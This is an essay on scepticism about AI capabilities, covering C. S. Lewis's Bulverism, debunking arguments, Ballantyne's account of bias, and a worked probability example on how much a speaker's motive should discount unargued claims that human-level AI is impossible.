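Some people who worry about catastrophic AI use the narrower term "capability denial" for refusing to believe what existing systems can already do. They suspect it comes more from dislike of AI than from fear of it. In a recent Pew Research Center poll, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about five to one. People often assume that something they dislike is bad in every respect, and so conclude that a technology they find harmful must also be useless. Others avoid admitting that AI is capable because they think it would give the companies free advertising. If they privately know better, what they say in public is strategic.

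The clearest cases come from internet forums, where users have dismissed genuine footage of humanoid robots from Chinese laboratories as AI-generated. These users reject a definite claim, that a robot moved in a certain way, despite good evidence for it. But even this may be an honest mistake. Some robot videos are fake, the laboratories often use smooth camera movements and empty offices that make real footage look artificial, and people have learned to distrust what they see on a screen.

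Companies have exaggerated what AI can do, and someone who has heard many inflated announcements has good reason to discount the next one, even when it is true. People who know little about computers may also fail to see how much has changed. They had assumed for years that a computer could understand a question, so a chatbot looks to them like a slightly better search engine.

It is easier to tell whether a sceptic is misinformed or in denial when the dispute is about what AI can do today. A sceptical accountant can give a current model a hard problem from her own work, one whose answer she knows and the model has not seen. If the model does well and she revises her opinion, she was probably just misinformed. If she decides the problem was too easy, and says the same of the next two, "denial" begins to be the right word. A claim about what machines will never do can't be tested this way.

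## When does a motive count against a claim?

Critics who can't test a claim about what machines will never do often turn to the motives of the person who made it. This is fair if she has only announced a conclusion, because her listeners have to take her word for it, and it matters whether she would have said the same thing whatever the evidence was. But other people can check a published argument, and her hopes and fears don't affect whether it works.

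### Bulverism

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from and ignoring what supports it. The writer Madsen Pirie gives the example of someone who ignores objections to a council's new bus timetable because they come only from property developers. The developers presumably have an interest in where the buses go, but they may know the area well and be right that the timetable is bad.

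C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, named a common form of this mistake in an essay of 1941, which he later expanded. He invented a man called Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. "Oh you say that because you are a man," his mother replied. Young Bulver realized that he would never have to refute anybody. He could assume that his opponent was wrong and explain how the poor man came to think so. Lewis called this "Bulverism". (The father was right about triangles.)

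An article from FEE, an American free-market foundation, retells Lewis's two real examples. If someone says that Elizabeth I was a great queen, a Freudian replies that her admirers have a mother-complex. If someone values economic freedom, a Marxist explains it by his class. People can argue about AI the same way. A believer might tell a doubter that she calls AI impossible because she fears for her job, and she might answer that he expects it soon because he owns shares in AI companies. Both may be right about the other's motives, but neither has given evidence about what machines can do.

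Lewis argued that a claim should be checked before anyone looks for the motive behind it. In his example, a man works through his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check his figures. His psychology is irrelevant if they are correct, but may help explain the mistake if they are wrong.

This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But suppose a friend who can't see them is deciding whether to lend the man money, and knows that he has overestimated his balance five times in a row. She should trust his latest figure less, even though his record doesn't prove that it is wrong. Lewis was wrong if he thought that a person's psychology never matters until someone has found the error.

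### Debunking arguments

A reader commenting on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis as saying that all beliefs have causes and that a reason is a special kind of cause. Lewis objects that Bulverism "tries to show that the other man has causes and not reasons". But sometimes a person's belief really does have causes and no reasons, and a critic can fairly point this out.

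Explaining what causes a belief can be a way of defending it. The philosopher Roger White (2010) gives an example in *You just believe that because*. He believes that Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory largely sustains his belief and is also his reason for holding it, since Owen is usually a boy's name.

Now change the example, so that he believes Tom has a boy only because he always wanted Tom to have one. He would have believed it just as firmly if the baby were a girl. This allows a debunking argument, which runs roughly as follows:

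1. A person holds a belief only because of a certain cause.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the fact that she holds it is no sign that it is true, and unless she has some other ground, she has no good reason to hold it.

This argument does not commit the genetic fallacy, because it concludes only that the belief lacks support. Tom's baby may still be a boy.

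When a doubter has published an argument, it is usually hard to show that the belief rests only on a motive. John Lucas wanted to escape the idea that people are automata, and he would presumably have wanted this just as much if minds were machines. But he also had an argument from Gödel's theorem. To debunk his belief, a critic would have to show that the argument played no part in sustaining it, and even then other people could still assess the argument.

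The critic also can't assume that AI is possible. A critic who reasons "AI is obviously possible, so only fear could make someone deny it" has assumed the point in dispute, as Bulver did.

### How to tell that someone is biased

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015) asks when people are entitled to discount someone's word because of bias. He treats bias as a tendency to judge some question unreliably, so a biased person can still be right. He examines four ways of concluding that an opponent is biased.

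The crudest way to argue that an opponent is biased is to reason, "I am right, so she is wrong, and since she is clever and has seen the same evidence, she must be biased." Ballantyne rejects this reasoning because it would let people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them, including those who know far more about the subject. Louis Rosenberg came close to this reasoning in his diagnosis of AI denialism.

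It is more reasonable to infer bias when someone rejects evidence so strong that no other opinion is reasonable. Ballantyne borrows the example of the Flat Earth Society from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who says that some of its members are very clever and know all about the photographs of Earth from space. But Ballantyne thinks that few of the disagreements people care about involve evidence this strong. Someone who insists that no chatbot can write a working program may be rejecting evidence as strong as those photographs. There is no comparable evidence that superintelligence is possible, so people who doubt it are not in the same position.

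The most useful method is to identify something that tends to distort judgement. At a school music contest, you are sure that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents are poor judges of their children's playing. But if he is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, you can no longer assume that he is biased. Ballantyne therefore wants critics to look properly for anything that might counteract a bias before discounting an opinion.

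AI researchers are harder to judge than Aksel's father. Everybody knows that being a parent can bias someone's judgment, but no experiment has shown that a threat to researchers' funding or status makes them call human-level AI impossible. A critic would also need to know that the researcher in question felt threatened and that nothing offset the threat's effect on her judgment. For example, she may have submitted her work to hostile reviewers, or she may want to protect a long public record of accurate forecasts.

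Ballantyne's example of the last method is the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who thinks he probably knows himself better than many of his colleagues know themselves. Fumerton concludes that when they disagree with him about politics or philosophy, the bias is more likely theirs. He admits that this makes him sound "like a bit of a jerk", though most people reason the same way without admitting it.

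Psychologists have found that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Ballantyne reports three causes of this "bias blind spot". First, people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by introspection, which seldom reveals bias. Second, they assume that they see the world as it is, so they conclude that a well-informed person who disagrees must be biased. In one experiment, students who opposed the American president's decision to invade Iraq attributed more self-interest to him than students who supported it did. Third, people like to think well of themselves. In one survey, 94 percent of college teachers rated their own work as above average.

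Ballantyne compares the blind spot to hypoxia, the oxygen shortage that affects pilots at high altitude. A hypoxic pilot's bad reasoning can seem perfectly good to her, so she needs an oxygen detector, and rechecking her fuel calculations won't help. He cites an experiment from about a century ago in which two scientists sat in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. Onlookers saw that they were blue and very shaky and opened the emergency tap. The scientists' notes, illegible until then, contain a barely legible complaint that "some bastard has turned tap".

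If people are this bad at detecting their own bias, an accusation of bias can "explode in our hands", as Ballantyne puts it, because whatever distorts the opponent's judgement may also distort the accuser's. For example, someone at an AI company who says that academic doubters are protecting their status has his own status to protect, and probably a financial interest such as stock options.

People also blame character too readily for what circumstances explain. When a cyclist crashes, onlookers tend to think he is reckless, though he may usually ride well and have been late for an appointment. Russell likewise suspected tribalism when the AI100 panel gave no argument, but the panel may have been summarizing a long report in a few paragraphs.

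Ballantyne still allows people to discount the views of Aksel's father, or of climate researchers paid by the oil industry. In harder cases, where a critic can't establish that the doubters are biased, he recommends that the critic treat their disagreement as evidence and become somewhat less confident that they are wrong. He also wonders whether thinkers could do something similar to a journal editor who lets a colleague handle a friend's paper, though he is unsure how this would work. In the dispute about AI, agreeing on a test beforehand would achieve part of this, because neither side could choose the standard after seeing the result.

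### Argument and testimony

A person's motive for making an argument does not affect whether the argument is sound. If a mathematician proves a theorem to humiliate a rival, the theorem is still true.

But few readers can check every argument themselves. Someone who can't follow a technical proof relies on referees and critics, so she accepts it partly on testimony. Many arguments also contain premises that readers have to take on trust, such as a report of what a machine did in an unpublished trial. A motive can matter there because an author who wants a certain result may describe the trial generously. It can also affect what she leaves out, just as a lawyer's closing speech can be true in every sentence and still omit the other side's case.

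An expert's unargued claim is only as reliable as the process that produced it. People trust a doctor who identifies a rash at a glance because such diagnoses are usually right, and doctors usually find out when they are wrong. Nobody has a record of correctly declaring things impossible for all future machines, so even an expert with no stake in the answer deserves less trust on this question than the doctor does on rashes.

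Sometimes the bias lies in how somebody chose the expert. Ballantyne mentions jurors, who may discount even honest experts because they know each lawyer looks for experts who support her side. Seth Baum expected that companies wanting to avoid regulation would have plenty of sincere skeptics to quote. If a company could always find one, the public learns almost nothing when it does.

### How much does a motive take away?

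Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that human-level AI is impossible. An expert then tells her it is impossible but gives no argument. How much should she change her estimate?

Start with an expert who follows the evidence but sometimes gets it wrong. Say that such experts call AI impossible 80 percent of the time if it really is impossible, and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. The statement is then eight times as likely if AI is impossible as if it is possible. This number is the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the listener's odds:

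- Her odds beforehand are 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, or one to four.
- Her odds afterwards are 0.25 × 8 = 2, or two to one.
- Two to one is a probability of 2/3, or about 67 percent.

Now suppose that half of these experts would call AI impossible whatever the evidence, perhaps because they fear for their field. The other half still follow the evidence. The chance of hearing "impossible" becomes

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.90 if AI is impossible
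- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55 if it is possible

The likelihood ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.55, or about 1.6. The listener's odds rise only from 0.25 to about 0.41, a probability of 29 percent. The same calculation gives these results for other shares:

| Experts who would say "impossible" regardless | Likelihood ratio | Probability that AI is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 67% |
| One in ten | 4.3 | 52% |
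| One in four | 2.6 | 40% |
| Half | 1.6 | 29% |
| All | 1 | 20% |

Even a small share of experts who would say "impossible" regardless of the truth greatly weakens the evidence. If one in ten would, the chance of hearing "impossible" when AI is possible nearly doubles, from 10 to 19 percent. If every expert would, hearing it leaves the listener at the 20 percent she started with. A motive can weaken the evidence but doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite, so a critic is wrong to conclude that AI must be coming because doubters are frightened.

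The one theoretical exception is that people might deny that AI is possible more often when it is, because they see the machines improving and panic. But for the statement to count in favour of AI being possible in this example, the motivated half would have to be at least 70 percentage points more likely to say "impossible" when AI is possible than when it isn't. Nobody has found evidence of an effect anywhere near that large.

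A motive also gives no reason to discount statements that go against it. Suppose every expert says that AI is either "possible" or "impossible", and half would say "impossible" whatever the evidence. Anyone who says "possible" must then belong to the half that follows the evidence, so her statement counts as much as it would if nobody had a motive. The same is true of people with a motive to say that AI is possible. Jensen Huang's company sells AI chips, so listeners should discount his claim that AGI has arrived, but they would not have that reason to discount a statement from him that AGI was a long way off.

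The figures are invented, and in real cases the share of experts who would say "impossible" regardless is the hardest number to estimate. Researchers struggle to separate motives from prior beliefs in experiments, and the bias blind spot leads people to overestimate this share among their opponents and underestimate it among their friends. But the calculation is the same whether these experts speak from fear, habit or carelessness. A listener can therefore give an unargued statement less weight without knowing the speaker's motive, as long as she has some reason to think the speaker might have made it without looking into the matter.

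### An order of assessment

Lewis was right that the claim should come before the person. Someone who wants to assess an impossibility claim fairly can work through the following steps in order:

1. Fix the claim. Write down what machines supposedly can't do, and whether the speaker means never, not in practice or not by a particular method.
2. Look for an argument, in the speaker's own work and not in a headline about it.
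3. Test the argument. If it holds, stop there, because no motive can spoil it. If it fails, the claim has lost that support, and what remains is the speaker's word.
4. Date the view against the threat. An opinion that is older than the danger can't have come from fear of it. A newer opinion is not suspect for that reason alone, since alarming machines are also new evidence.
5. Check whether the belief changed or only the wording. Compare what the same person said earlier, and allow for editors and publishers who prefer bold claims.
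6. Apply the same test to believers. Imagine that someone with a similar stake in the opposite conclusion had made an equally unsupported statement, and ask whether it would have seemed acceptable.
7. Ask what would change the speaker's mind, preferably before the next result comes in.

Imagining the opposite case worked in the experiment Kunda reviewed, but it does not reliably correct one's own bias. Ballantyne cites psychologists who warn that people who try hard to argue against their own judgement often end up more convinced that it was right. It is safer to ask someone who disagrees to carry out this step.

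### Three claims assessed

The AI100 panel's claim that superhuman robots are probably not "even possible" is hard to assess even at the first step, because the panel did not define "superhuman". The panel also gave no argument for impossibility in its Overview, so the claim is testimony. Its timing is consistent with a motive, but there is no evidence that any member's belief had changed.

Although the report has seventeen names under it, this sentence should count for little more than one person's opinion, because the panel issued one text and outsiders can't tell how many members thought about the sentence. If two experts who followed the evidence had independently called AI impossible, the listener in the example would have gone from 20 percent to 94 percent. A careless remark about films would deserve roughly the same discount as a tribal one, so Russell was right to give the sentence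 little weight, and he could have done so without mentioning tribalism. Huang's and Greg Brockman's statements that AGI has arrived deserve the same treatment. The Overview gives no indication of what would change the panel's mind about whether AI is possible.

Peter Denning's argument from tacit knowledge fails because learning systems have encoded skills that nobody could write down. It would fail even if Denning had no feelings about AI. His hope of celebrating what makes people different from machines is no further reason to reject the argument, though it is a reason to be cautious about taking his word for the conclusion.

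Denning's doubts predate ChatGPT by years, which helps his case. A critic would need drafts or letters to find out whether he strengthened his wording because he grew more confident or because his publisher wanted a stronger sentence. Denning could answer the last question by naming a task that requires human tacit knowledge and agreeing beforehand on how to tell whether a machine has done it.

The intractability proof by van Rooij and colleagues is the most precise of the three claims and the easiest to assess. Guerzhoy found the gap between arbitrary data and human behaviour by reading the proof. The timing looks more suspicious for van Rooij and her colleagues than for Denning, because they published after ChatGPT had made the threat vivid. They also had reasons to welcome the result. Neither fact affects whether the proof works. Readers who can't follow the mathematics can still find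 out what Guerzhoy's objection is and look for a reply to it.

Until someone repairs the proof, readers who accept van Rooij's conclusion are relying on her judgement. That judgement is worth something, because she has studied the computational limits of minds for years. But it is unclear what a machine could do to change her mind, since she and her colleagues attribute apparent successes to uncritical testing. People who call AGI inevitable should also have to say what would count as failure, and how long they would wait before conceding it.
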